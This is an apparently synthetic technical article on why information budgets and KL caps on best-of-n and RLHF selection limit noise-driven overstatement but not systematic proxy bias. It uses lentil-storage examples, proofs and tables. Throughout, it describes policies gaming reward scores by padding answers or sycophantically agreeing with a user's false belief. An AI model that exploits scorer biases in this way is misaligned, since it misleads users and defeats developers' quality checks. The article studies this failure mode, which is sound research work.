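# Why limits on how hard we select do not protect against systematic bias in a proxy score

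## What does an information budget on selection promise?

Developers often improve a language model's answers by selection, which means generating many candidate answers, scoring them, and favouring the ones that score well. The scores come from paid labelers or from a second model that imitates them, and both make mistakes, so selecting hard enough favours overrated answers as well as good ones. An information budget caps how hard developers may select, measured in the units of information theory. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that such a cap limits how much random mistakes can inflate the scores of the selected answers. The guarantee does not cover systematic mistakes, such as a labeler's habit of overrating long answers.

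Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked lentils keep in the fridge. The chatbot writes sixteen answers, a labeler scores each from 0 to 10, and the person sees only the highest-scoring answer.

The labeler's number is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the answer's *true value*. True value is how good the answer is by the standard the developer cares about, which for leftovers is roughly whether a person who follows the advice eats safely. A hurried labeler might give a 9 to a long, fluent answer that deserves a 3 because it gives the wrong number of days. The *reference policy* is the probability distribution over answers that candidates are drawn from before any selection. For a question about lentils, it might produce "four days" 60% of the time. In the experiments reported in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the reference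 policy was a small open model that wrote 600 responses to each prompt.

*Best-of-n* draws n candidates from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Here n = 16. The method is crude, but it works. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 outperformed the version of WebGPT trained by reinforcement learning. WebGPT was an OpenAI system that browsed websites to answer questions. No labeler can read sixteen drafts of everything a chatbot writes, so developers usually train a *reward model* on people's preferences and use its predictions as the proxy score.

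Experimenters cannot observe an answer's true value directly, so they rely on *gold labels*, which are judgements from a source they trust not to share the proxy's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) generated these labels synthetically, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller models on its labels to produce the proxy scores.

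### Three parts of the error

For an answer y to a question x, the proxy score breaks down as

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + c(x) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon .$$

The term c(x) is a *constant offset*, an error that is the same for every candidate answer to a question, as when a generous labeler adds two points to everything. The term b(x,y) is *systematic bias*, an error that varies predictably with some feature of the answer, such as one extra point per hundred words. The last term, ε, is *independent noise*, such as the error from a misread line or a bad mood. It is drawn anew for each rating and has mean zero, so it averages out over many ratings.

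Three of the lentil answers are enough to tell these apart. Each of the last three columns adds one kind of error to the true value.

| Answer | Words | True value | With a constant offset of 2 | With 1 point per 100 words | With one draw of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| B | 150 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| C | 400 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Winner | | A | A | C | B |

The constant offset raises all three scores by two points, so A still wins. The credit for length adds one point to A's score, one and a half to B's and four to C's, so C wins although it is the worst answer. Noise also makes A lose in this single rating, but over a hundred ratings the noisy averages move back toward 7, 6 and 5. With the credit for length, the averages over a hundred ratings are still 8, 7.5 and 9.

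The length credit does not fully cancel when we compare candidates, because the same rule gives them different amounts. Credits of 1, 1.5 and 4, for example, average about 2.2. That average acts as a constant offset and does not affect the ranking, but the departures from it (−1.2, −0.7 and +1.8) can.

Gao and colleagues note that reward model scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing of substance. They shifted each model's scores to make the reference policy average 0, but did so after the experiments, so the shift did not affect which answers best-of-n picked. A bias toward longer answers is a more practical worry. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, course notes on training from human feedback, says that a typical symptom of selecting too hard is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

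Metrology, the science of measurement, uses a coarser distinction. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for its standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement, and the rest is random error. By that definition, the generous labeler and the length-loving labeler both make systematic errors. Grouping them is reasonable when weighing a parcel, because both errors make the reading wrong, but when choosing among candidates only the length-loving labeler does harm.

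What counts as noise also depends on what we repeat. If a second labeler rates the same answer, the rating will usually differ a little. But a reward model run twice on the same answer normally gives the same score, so rescoring reveals no noise. It is more useful to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model on them. Error that changes from one such model to the next is noise, and error that they all share is offset or bias.

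### Units and measures

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one of sixteen equally likely drafts takes four such questions, or 4 bits. A *nat* measures the same thing using logarithms to base e instead of base 2. One bit is 0.69 nats, so 4 bits is log 16 = 2.77 nats. Logarithms from here on are to base e.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one random quantity tells about another. Formally, it is the average of

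$$\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

the log of how much likelier two outcomes are together than they would be if the quantities had nothing to do with each other. Seeing the top of a fair coin settles what is on the underside, which makes 1 bit. Seeing one coin tells nothing about another coin, which makes 0.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. OpenAI gives a special case in which a procedure draws from the reference policy until an answer falls in a chosen set, then returns that answer. The procedure's KL divergence from the reference policy is minus the log of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. If one in eight of the reference policy's lentil answers runs past 300 words, a filter that returns only those answers has a KL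 divergence of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, from the reference policy.

The last definition concerns the size of errors. A random quantity X is *sub-Gaussian* with spread σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the average of $e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every λ. Normal noise with a standard deviation of one point is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. Ratings from 0 to 10 are always sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than 5. A quantity whose tails shrink only exponentially is not sub-Gaussian, because extreme values occur far more often than under a normal curve.

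### A cap on what the choice reveals about the noise

One kind of budget limits the mutual information between the choice and the noise in the scores. It comes from statistics, where the candidates are findings rather than answers. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe an analyst, Alice, who has data on the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people. She computes how strongly each gene correlates with weight change and reports the strongest correlation. When someone repeats the study, that correlation tends to be smaller, because Alice chose the gene partly for a correlation that chance had inflated in her data. This effect is called the winner's curse.

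The labeler in the lentil scene is in Alice's position. The winning draft owes its place partly to a lucky rating, and a second rating would on average be lower. The amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the score it would get on average if rated again is the *selection overstatement*. (Russo and Zou call it "bias", an unlucky word where labelers have biases of their own.)

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example of how badly an analyst can overfit when there is nothing real to find. The label she is trying to predict is a coin flip, unrelated to anything. She checks how often each feature predicts the label correctly in her data, keeps the features that beat 50%, and lets them vote. With about as many features as data points, the vote is right 67% of the time on her data and 50% of the time on new data. The remedy Smith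 surveys is to limit how much the early steps reveal about the particular data set, since an analyst can only overfit to what she has learned about it.

For a choice among fixed drafts the accounting is simple. Russo and Zou work out the extremes:

- A choice made before any ratings come in has zero mutual information with the noise, and its overstatement is zero too.
- Taking the highest of m scores that differ only by noise costs log m nats, because each candidate is equally likely to win and the scores settle which one does.
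- Taking one at random from the top m₀ costs log(m/m₀). A random pick from the best four of sixteen therefore costs log 4, which is 2 bits where best-of-16 costs 4.

By this measure, best-of-n selection uses at most log n of information. This follows from Smith's observation that a result someone can write down in k bits reveals at most k bits about the data. Naming one of sixteen drafts takes four bits, so the choice reveals at most four. It can reveal much less. If one draft is so far ahead that it wins every time the drafts are rated, the noise doesn't affect the choice and the information used is close to zero.

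### A cap on distance from the reference policy

People who train language models limit selection with a cap on KL divergence. They look for the policy with the highest average proxy score among those within K nats of the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues call K the divergence budget and describe such a constraint as the consensus recipe against optimizing a proxy too hard. A small divergence is also desirable because the model largely keeps the reference policy's abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

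Developers often penalise divergence instead of setting a hard limit on it. Training then maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ideal solution to this problem, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. At λ = 1, if one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. A smaller λ favours high-scoring answers more strongly and increases the divergence.

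Best-of-n has no λ, but it moves the distribution too, and the distance is easy to compute. Replace each answer's score by its rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. If there are no ties, u for a single draft is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts has a rank below some level τ only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability τⁿ, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$ where a single draft's has density 1. The KL divergence is the winner's average of the log of that ratio:

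$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because log u averages −1/n for the winner. For the sixteen lentil answers this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

| n | log n, the most the choice can cost (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
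| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

The KL figure is lower by up to one nat because it measures how much likelier certain answers become across all the drafts the model might have written. The log n column gives the information needed to identify the winner among n drafts already written. An answer can only win if it is among the n drafts, so best-of-n can make it at most n times likelier, and only answers at the very top of the score range reach that limit.

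Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which puts it log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Repeated answers cause the gap. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is under a thousandth of a nat for n = 16 and answers rarer than one in a million. Longer free-form text usually meets this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) found that the formula is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

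OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence before true value began to fall. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats only when n is around 60,000. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Newer measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues are consistent with this. Best-of-n came close to the best possible gain at every budget they tried, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short of it.

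### The promise

A modest cap on mutual information looks reassuring because it keeps the overstatement from selection from growing faster than the square root of the budget. Russo and Zou proved that this overstatement is at most the spread σ of the noise times the square root of twice the budget in nats. For sixteen lentil answers and noise with a spread of one point, that ceiling is about 2.4 points. Doubling it takes four times the budget, which for best-of-n means 65,536 drafts, because the budget is the logarithm of the number of drafts.

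A cap on KL divergence gives a guarantee of the same form. Mroueh showed that if the scores of the reference policy's answers have sub-Gaussian tails, the average score can exceed the reference policy's average by at most σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence, where σ is now the spread of those scores. Aouad and colleagues trace this square-root law back to Russo and Zou, and add that the KL budget should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons the proxy score is based on.

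Some of the same work is explicit about which errors it covers. OpenAI explicitly sets aside the possibility that human preferences themselves fail to measure what matters. In Aouad and colleagues' model, labeling errors are random and their probability depends only on the difference in true value between the two answers, so the model cannot represent a labeler who favors length. In their analysis of averaged reward models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that the models' errors cancel on average, and they leave systematic biases to future work. Russo and Zou's bound is restricted by its definition of a candidate's "true value" as the average over repeated measurements. For answer C, which gets credit for its length, that average is 9 rather than 5.

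## Why does a bound on noise say nothing about systematic bias?

A labeler who favors long answers gives a long answer extra credit every time she rates it, so the extra credit is part of the answer's average rating. Russo and Zou bound how much selection overstates a score relative to that average, and none of the five steps in their proof depends on how large the average is.

### The theorem and its proof

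Suppose a labeler rates m drafts. Let $\phi_i$ be the score of draft i, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ the list of all m scores, and $\mu_i$ the average score that draft i would get over many independent ratings. Let T be the draft that selection picks, which is random because the scores are. If every difference $\phi_i-\mu_i$ is sub-Gaussian with spread σ, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\bigr| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\boldsymbol{\phi})},$$

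where I(T;**φ**) is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. The left side is the selection overstatement. This is Proposition 3.1 in the 2016 version of the paper and Proposition 1 in the version that Russo and Zou published in a journal in 2020. The errors in different drafts' scores may depend on one another, and the selection rule can be anything, including a hunch.

The main tool is an inequality that usually goes by the names of Donsker and Varadhan. For two distributions P and Q and a random quantity X,

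$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^X] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Suppose we multiply Q's probabilities by $e^X$ and rescale them to total 1. The right side of the inequality minus the left side is exactly the KL divergence of P from this reweighted Q, which is never negative, so the inequality holds. If large values of X are rare under Q, then X can have a large average under P only when P is far from Q.

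The proof then runs as follows.

1. Split the information by winner. The mutual information I(T;**φ**) is an average over the possible winners. For each draft i, it takes the KL divergence between the distribution of the scores when draft i wins and their distribution overall.
2. Keep only the winner's own score. Ignoring the other scores can only lower a KL divergence, so the information is at least the average of the divergences for $\phi_i$ alone.
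3. Apply the inequality with $X=\lambda(\phi_i-\mu_i)$, where λ is any number. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average of $\phi_i-\mu_i$ in the cases where draft i wins. The first term on the left becomes $\lambda\Delta_i$. The sub-Gaussian condition keeps the logarithm at or below $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. The divergence for draft i is therefore at least $\lambda\Delta_i-\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$.
4. Pick the λ that makes this largest, which is $\Delta_i/\sigma^2$. The divergence is at least $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$.
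5. Average over winners. This gives $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T^2]\le 2\sigma^2 I(T;\boldsymbol{\phi})$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the theorem.

The proof needs the sub-Gaussian condition only to bound the logarithm. Russo and Zou also treat noise with somewhat heavier tails, for which the condition holds only when λ is below 1/b. The bound then becomes $b\,I+\sigma^2/2b$, which grows linearly with the information instead of with its square root.

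The bound can be loose because it counts everything the choice reveals about the scores, including the scores of losing drafts. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who uses the first result only as a source of random numbers for picking among the others. The choice then reveals about log m nats of information about the first result, yet the overstatement is zero because the noise in the chosen result did not affect the choice.

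The average $\mu_i$ appears in the proof only inside the difference $\phi_i-\mu_i$, so adding four points to both the score and the average of answer C leaves the proof unchanged.

### The bound on pure noise

Russo and Zou check the theorem on a case where all m candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The choice then uses log m nats of information, so the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Statisticians have long known the average of the highest of m normal draws, so we can see how far the bound is above it.

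| Candidates | Bound, with σ = 1 | Actual overstatement | Actual as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 87% |

The two figures keep converging as m grows, so the bound is good for its purpose, and no general theorem with the same inputs could be much tighter.

They also simulated a case in which one of 1,000 candidates was truly better. Its average was between 1 and 4, the other 999 had an average of 0, and all had a noise spread of 1. As the better candidate's average rose, selection picked it more reliably, and both the information used and the overstatement fell. But the simulation treats anything that raises a candidate's average as signal, and that would include a credit for length.

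### What the average contains

In the terms of the earlier breakdown, and with the constant offset set to zero, the average $\mu_i$ equals the true value $v_i$ plus the systematic bias $b_i$. The winner's true value is then

$$v_T \;=\; \phi_T \;-\; (\phi_T-\mu_T) \;-\; b_T ,$$

or its score, minus its overstatement, minus its bias. The theorem limits the average size of the middle term, and the bias term does not appear in it.

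Lentil answers A and C have true values of 7 and 5. With one point of credit per 100 words, their average scores are 8 and 9. If each rating also carries normal noise with a standard deviation of one point, C wins 76% of the time. The winner's score averages 9.20, which consists of 5.48 points of true value, 3.28 points of credit for length and 0.44 points of overstatement from noise. The choice uses 0.55 nats, so the theorem caps the overstatement from noise at 1.05 points, but it does not limit the credit for length.

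A better proof would not help, because the same ratings are consistent with different amounts of bias. Suppose that long answers really do serve people better and C deserves its 9, or that C deserves a 5 and labelers add 4 for its length, or that it deserves a 1 and they add 8. The ratings, the spread of the noise, the choice and the information used are the same in all three cases. A theorem that takes only those quantities as inputs must give the same bound in each case, so it cannot cap a bias that might be 0, 4 or 8.

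Russo and Zou define true signal as the part of the data that "is preserved in a replication dataset" and noise as the part that changes. Their theorem's bound grows with information about the noise, which they call "bad" information. A second labeler from the same pool would also give C extra credit for its length, so by this definition the credit is signal, and information about it is not "bad".

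### A choice that uses no information

Without noise, the labeler gives A an 8 and C a 9 every time. Because the scores are constant, the choice carries no information about noise, so the mutual information is zero and so is the bound. The overstatement is also zero, since C's score of 9 is exactly its average. C still wins every time, and its true value is still 5, so selection loses two points of true value without using any of the budget.

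The case is artificial, but real ratings get closer to it as labelers become more consistent. In the table, the length credit stays at one point per 100 words and only the noise shrinks.

| Spread of noise | How often C wins | Information used (nats) | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
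| 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

From top to bottom, the noise bound gets tighter but the winner's average true value falls. When ratings are noisy, A sometimes wins through a lucky score. When ratings are clean, the credit for length decides every comparison, so A always loses. A labeler with the same one-point noise but no preference for length would pick A 92% of the time, for an average true value of 6.8.

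Selection can also use zero information by never looking at the ratings. Russo and Zou's second analyst, Bob, has the same gene data as Alice. Before he computes any correlations he drops the half of the genes that always show low expression. Such filtering is often harmless by their measure. If the measurements are normal, for instance, an analyst can pick the marker with the highest sample variance without inflating its sample mean at all, because the two statistics are independent. A developer who discards every draft under 300 words before anyone rates the rest is in Bob's position. The filter reveals nothing about rating noise, so it creates no overstatement, and every surviving draft is long. (A cap on KL divergence would charge for this filter.)

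### Guarantees for models trained on labels

Reward models learn from a sample of labels, and theorists have also bounded the *generalization error* of that step. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) defines this as the expected difference between a model's error on the whole population and its error on the training data. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) bounds this difference using the mutual information between a learning algorithm's input and its output. This is close to Russo and Zou's setting, with the training data in place of the ratings and the trained model in place of the chosen draft.

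*PAC-Bayes bounds* ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct") use a KL divergence instead. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), they go back to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester. The developer writes down a distribution π over possible models before seeing any labels, and training turns it into another distribution ρ. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n labels,

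$$\text{error on new labels} \;\le\; \text{error on training labels} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here the divergence is between distributions over models and does not measure how far a policy's answers have moved. Both errors count disagreements with labels. *VRM* (2026) contains such a bound for a reward model. Its data are prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer, all drawn from one unknown distribution, and the model errs when it fails to score the preferred answer higher. The bound in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns data in which "preferred" means preferred by a human labeler. In both cases the population consists of more pairs with the same kind of label.

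Suppose labelers prefer the longer answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. A developer considers two rules, "longer wins" and "shorter wins", and gives each half of the prior weight. Choosing one takes one bit, so the KL term is log 2, or 0.69. "Longer wins" has a 20% error on the training labels. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 0.021, so with 95% confidence the rule's error on new pairs is at most 22.1%. The developer can therefore be confident that these labelers will prefer the longer answer in at least 77.9% of new pairs from the same source, including pairs for prompts nobody has written yet.

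The rule "longer wins" also works on new pairs, so it is not overfitted to the training pairs. It is among the simplest rules anyone could learn, so the guarantee for it is among the tightest, and that guarantee means the labelers' bias will transfer to new pairs. Checking the rule against a held-out set of labels would confirm it, because those labels have the same bias.

Russo and Zou's classification result also does not cover systematic bias. It compares a classifier's training error with its "true error rate", the share of cases it gets wrong on a fresh draw of the labels. If every labeler always prefers the longer answer, a classifier that always picks the longer answer has a true error rate of zero.

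*Max-information* is stricter than mutual information because it limits the largest factor, not the average log factor, by which seeing the outcome can change the probability of any data set. With k bits, that factor is at most $2^k$. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses it to correct significance tests that analysts choose after looking at the data, by dividing the significance threshold by $2^k$. Smith shows that the same correction works for any choice an analyst can write down in k bits. An analyst who notices that longer answers tend to win, and then tests this on the same pairs, has used one bit and should test at 0.025 instead of 0.05. With 8,000 wins out of 10,000, the result passes easily. A false discovery would be a finding that vanished in the population of labels, but this one is correct, because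 these labelers really do favour long answers.

A strong length bias raises max-information, but only because it puts one candidate far ahead. Russo and Zou show that max-information rises as one candidate pulls ahead, while mutual information falls. In the lentil example with a noise spread of 0.25, mutual information is 0.017 nats, but max-information is about 6 nats because a rare win for A would be strong evidence of an odd rating. Max-information would be just as high if C deserved its lead, so a high value does not show that the score is biased.

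### When the labels themselves are wrong

The guarantees for training a policy have the same limit. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model against a reward model. Their argument relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt changes the result only a little. They assume that the true rewards are available and that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer. If the features are varied enough, they prove that training on enough prompts recovers the true weights exactly, with high probability. Now suppose that the rewards come from labelers who favor long answers, and that length is one of the features. The proof would still apply, so training would recover the labelers' weight on length just as exactly.

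Collecting more labels can make systematic bias worse, because the reward model learns the bias more accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines how raters' judgments shift with their state at the time. These shifts push preferences in a consistent direction, and raters who work under the same conditions can share them, so the paper classes them as systematic label noise that a reward model is likely to learn. In its example, the probability that raters prefer one answer to another shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log of the odds that one answer beats another equals the difference in their rewards, so a probability of 0.53 corresponds to a difference of 0.12. Sampling error of about 0.05 hides the shift when the pair has 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels the error falls to 0.005 and the reward model learns the shift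 accurately. A policy trained with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 would then, in the ideal case, multiply the probability of the favoured answer relative to the other by 3.3.

At least one recent bound does include true value. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split the gap between a policy's measured performance and its performance on the target reward into three parts. The first is sampling error from having finitely many prompts and answers, which shrinks as developers collect more. The second comes from the way training code estimates and clips the KL penalty. The third is the reward model's error against the target reward, which is at most its root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor for how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

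Suppose the lentil answers A, B and C are equally likely at first. Their length credits of 1, 1.5 and 4 points then have a root mean square of 2.53. A policy that always returns C multiplies this by √3, so the bound is 4.4 points, and the actual bias is 4. The bound is a useful cap on systematic bias here, but calculating it required knowing the length credits. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the error term is "typically not directly observable from pairwise preference labels in practice". Using more prompts or sampling more answers does not reduce the error.

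### What the theorem claims

A statistician could fairly reply that nobody claimed these bounds cover systematic bias. Russo and Zou say openly that they measure overstatement against repeated studies, and for Alice this is the right target. If her laboratory's machine over-reads one gene in people who are losing weight, the correlation will appear in every study that uses the machine, and no one would expect a theorem about data exploration to catch it. Smith is equally clear that the goal is to learn about the population from which the data came. The mathematics is sound, and its terms are defined.

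Reading "true value", "true error" and "overfitting" in their everyday senses makes these guarantees seem to cover systematic bias. Selection under a small information budget cannot exploit scorer mistakes that would come out differently in a second rating, but it can still exploit mistakes that would repeat. Similarly, a reward model's generalization guarantee covers only what the same labelers would mark, which may differ from what people want. *VRM* has the subtitle *Teaching Reward Models to Understand Authentic Human Preferences*, but its theorem covers agreement with preference labels. Extending that result to authentic preferences requires assuming that the labels have no systematic bias.

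A policy that has learned to pad its answers may not have overfitted its reward model in the sense of these theorems, because the padding earns the same extra score on new prompts and with new labels. People also call this overfitting, but the standard remedies, such as more training data or a simpler model, would leave the padding in place.

The 2.4-point bound worked out earlier for best-of-16 covers only losses from luck, not all the damage that selection can do. If the credit for length rises to two points per 100 words and the noise is removed, a 400-word answer with a true value of 2 scores 10 and beats answer A, which scores 9 and has a true value of 7. The loss is five points, even though the choice used no information about the noise.

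## How many bits does it take to exploit a bias?

A cap on mutual information with the noise does not limit how much a policy can exploit a bias that repeats from one rating to the next. A cap on KL divergence does, because a policy that flatters its users more often than the reference policy diverges from it. The divergence needed to exploit the bias is easy to calculate, and for a feature that is already common the minimum is one or two bits per answer.

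### The price of a yes-or-no feature

Suppose a user writes that cooked lentils surely keep for three weeks in the fridge. The reference policy agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%, and labelers overrate agreement. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before selection and q the share afterwards. Whatever else selection does to the answers, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at least the divergence between two coin flips, one with probability q of heads and the other with probability p:

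$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This holds because sorting the answers into two piles and ignoring everything else about them cannot raise a KL divergence. (This is the data processing inequality, which Mroueh uses to bound the divergence of best-of-n.) A policy can reach the minimum by flipping the q-coin to decide between agreeing and correcting, then drawing one of the reference policy's own answers of that kind. This changes only how often it agrees.

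| Share of agreeing answers, starting from 30% | Minimum price (bits) | Price of the last ten points (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1.74 | 0.59 |

Doubling the share of agreeing answers takes 0.28 bits, the KL divergence of keeping the better of two drafts. The first ten percentage points take almost no bits, and the last ten take about eighteen times as many as the first.

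Certainty costs log(1/p), and no amount of selection can spend more than that on the feature alone. The model with two equally likely outputs in the paper by Beirami and colleagues is the case p = 50%, where the limit is one bit however many drafts compete. (Rare features cost more, since log(1/p) grows as p shrinks.)

Making a feature certain when it normally appears 30% of the time takes 1.2 nats of selection. These amounts add up for independent features, so a limit of 10 nats, about where OpenAI saw true value start to fall in reinforcement learning, is enough to make eight such features certain at once.

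### The price of a feature that comes in degrees

Length varies by degree. If a feature follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, raising its average by δ standard deviations takes at least δ²/2 nats, and shifting the whole distribution up by δ standard deviations achieves this minimum. B nats therefore allow a shift of at most √(2B) standard deviations. Half a nat allows a shift of one standard deviation, 2 nats allow two, and 4.5 nats allow three.

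The 1.84 nats of best-of-16 could therefore raise the average of a normally distributed feature by at most 1.92 standard deviations. When the feature alone decides the winner, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, so the limit is fairly tight.

Mroueh proved the square-root cap for scores, but the proof works for any sub-Gaussian quantity, including word counts or a measure of how confident an answer sounds. If the tails are somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution, the cap gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. With still heavier tails, the protection can fail altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this failure for KL penalties when errors in the score are heavy-tailed.

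### Two covariance formulas

These bit counts are minimums for a policy that selects for only one feature. A real score rewards several things together, so the next step is to work out how much selecting on the score increases that feature.

Training with a KL penalty and best-of-n both multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by some weight w. The weights average 1 under the reference policy, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer. Its average after selection is the reference policy's average of g × w, and subtracting the old average leaves a covariance:

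$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,w).$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for both methods. In the paper, g measures sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorems hold for any bounded feature.

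Ideal training with a KL penalty of λ multiplies an answer's probability by a weight of $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ divided by its average. For best-of-n, the weight is $n\,u^{n-1}$, the density of the winner's rank u from the earlier KL calculation. In best-of-16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

In both formulas, the direction of the change depends on whether the feature is over-represented among high-scoring answers from the reference policy. The methods respond differently to the size of a bias. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so once every answer that agrees outscores every answer that doesn't, raising the credit for agreement from five points to ten changes nothing. In training with a KL penalty, a larger credit always raises the weight on answers that agree.

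The formula for a yes-or-no feature becomes simpler still. Let m₁ be the average of $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ among the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average among its corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. If labelers add one point for agreement and the scores are otherwise alike in the two groups, then m₁/m₀ is $e^{1/\lambda}$. At λ = 1 that turns odds of 3 to 7 into 8.2 to 7, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 54%.

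The factor p(1−p) is largest when the reference policy is evenly divided and zero when the policy always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this kind of amplification.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the same identity for KL-penalised training, with a second score in place of g. That score can be true value, so the same formula describes both how much of a bias selection picks up and how the quality of the answers changes.

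### Why the first bits buy the most

When selection is weak, λ is large and every weight is close to 1. The weight is then approximately

$$w \approx 1+\frac{\text{score}-\text{average score}}{\lambda}.$$

Put this into the covariance formula, and the feature shifts by about Cov(g, score)/λ. With ρ for the correlation between the feature and the score, and σ for their spreads, this equals $\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_{\text{score}}/\lambda$. The KL divergence is the reference policy's average of w log w, which for weights near 1 is about half the variance of w, or $\sigma_{\text{score}}^2/2\lambda^2$. Eliminating λ gives

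$$\text{shift in } g \;\approx\; \rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The feature shifts by its correlation ρ with the score, times its standard deviation, times the square root of twice the budget. This rule is exact at every budget when the feature and the score are jointly normal, and when ρ = 1 it gives the cap from the bell-curve calculation.

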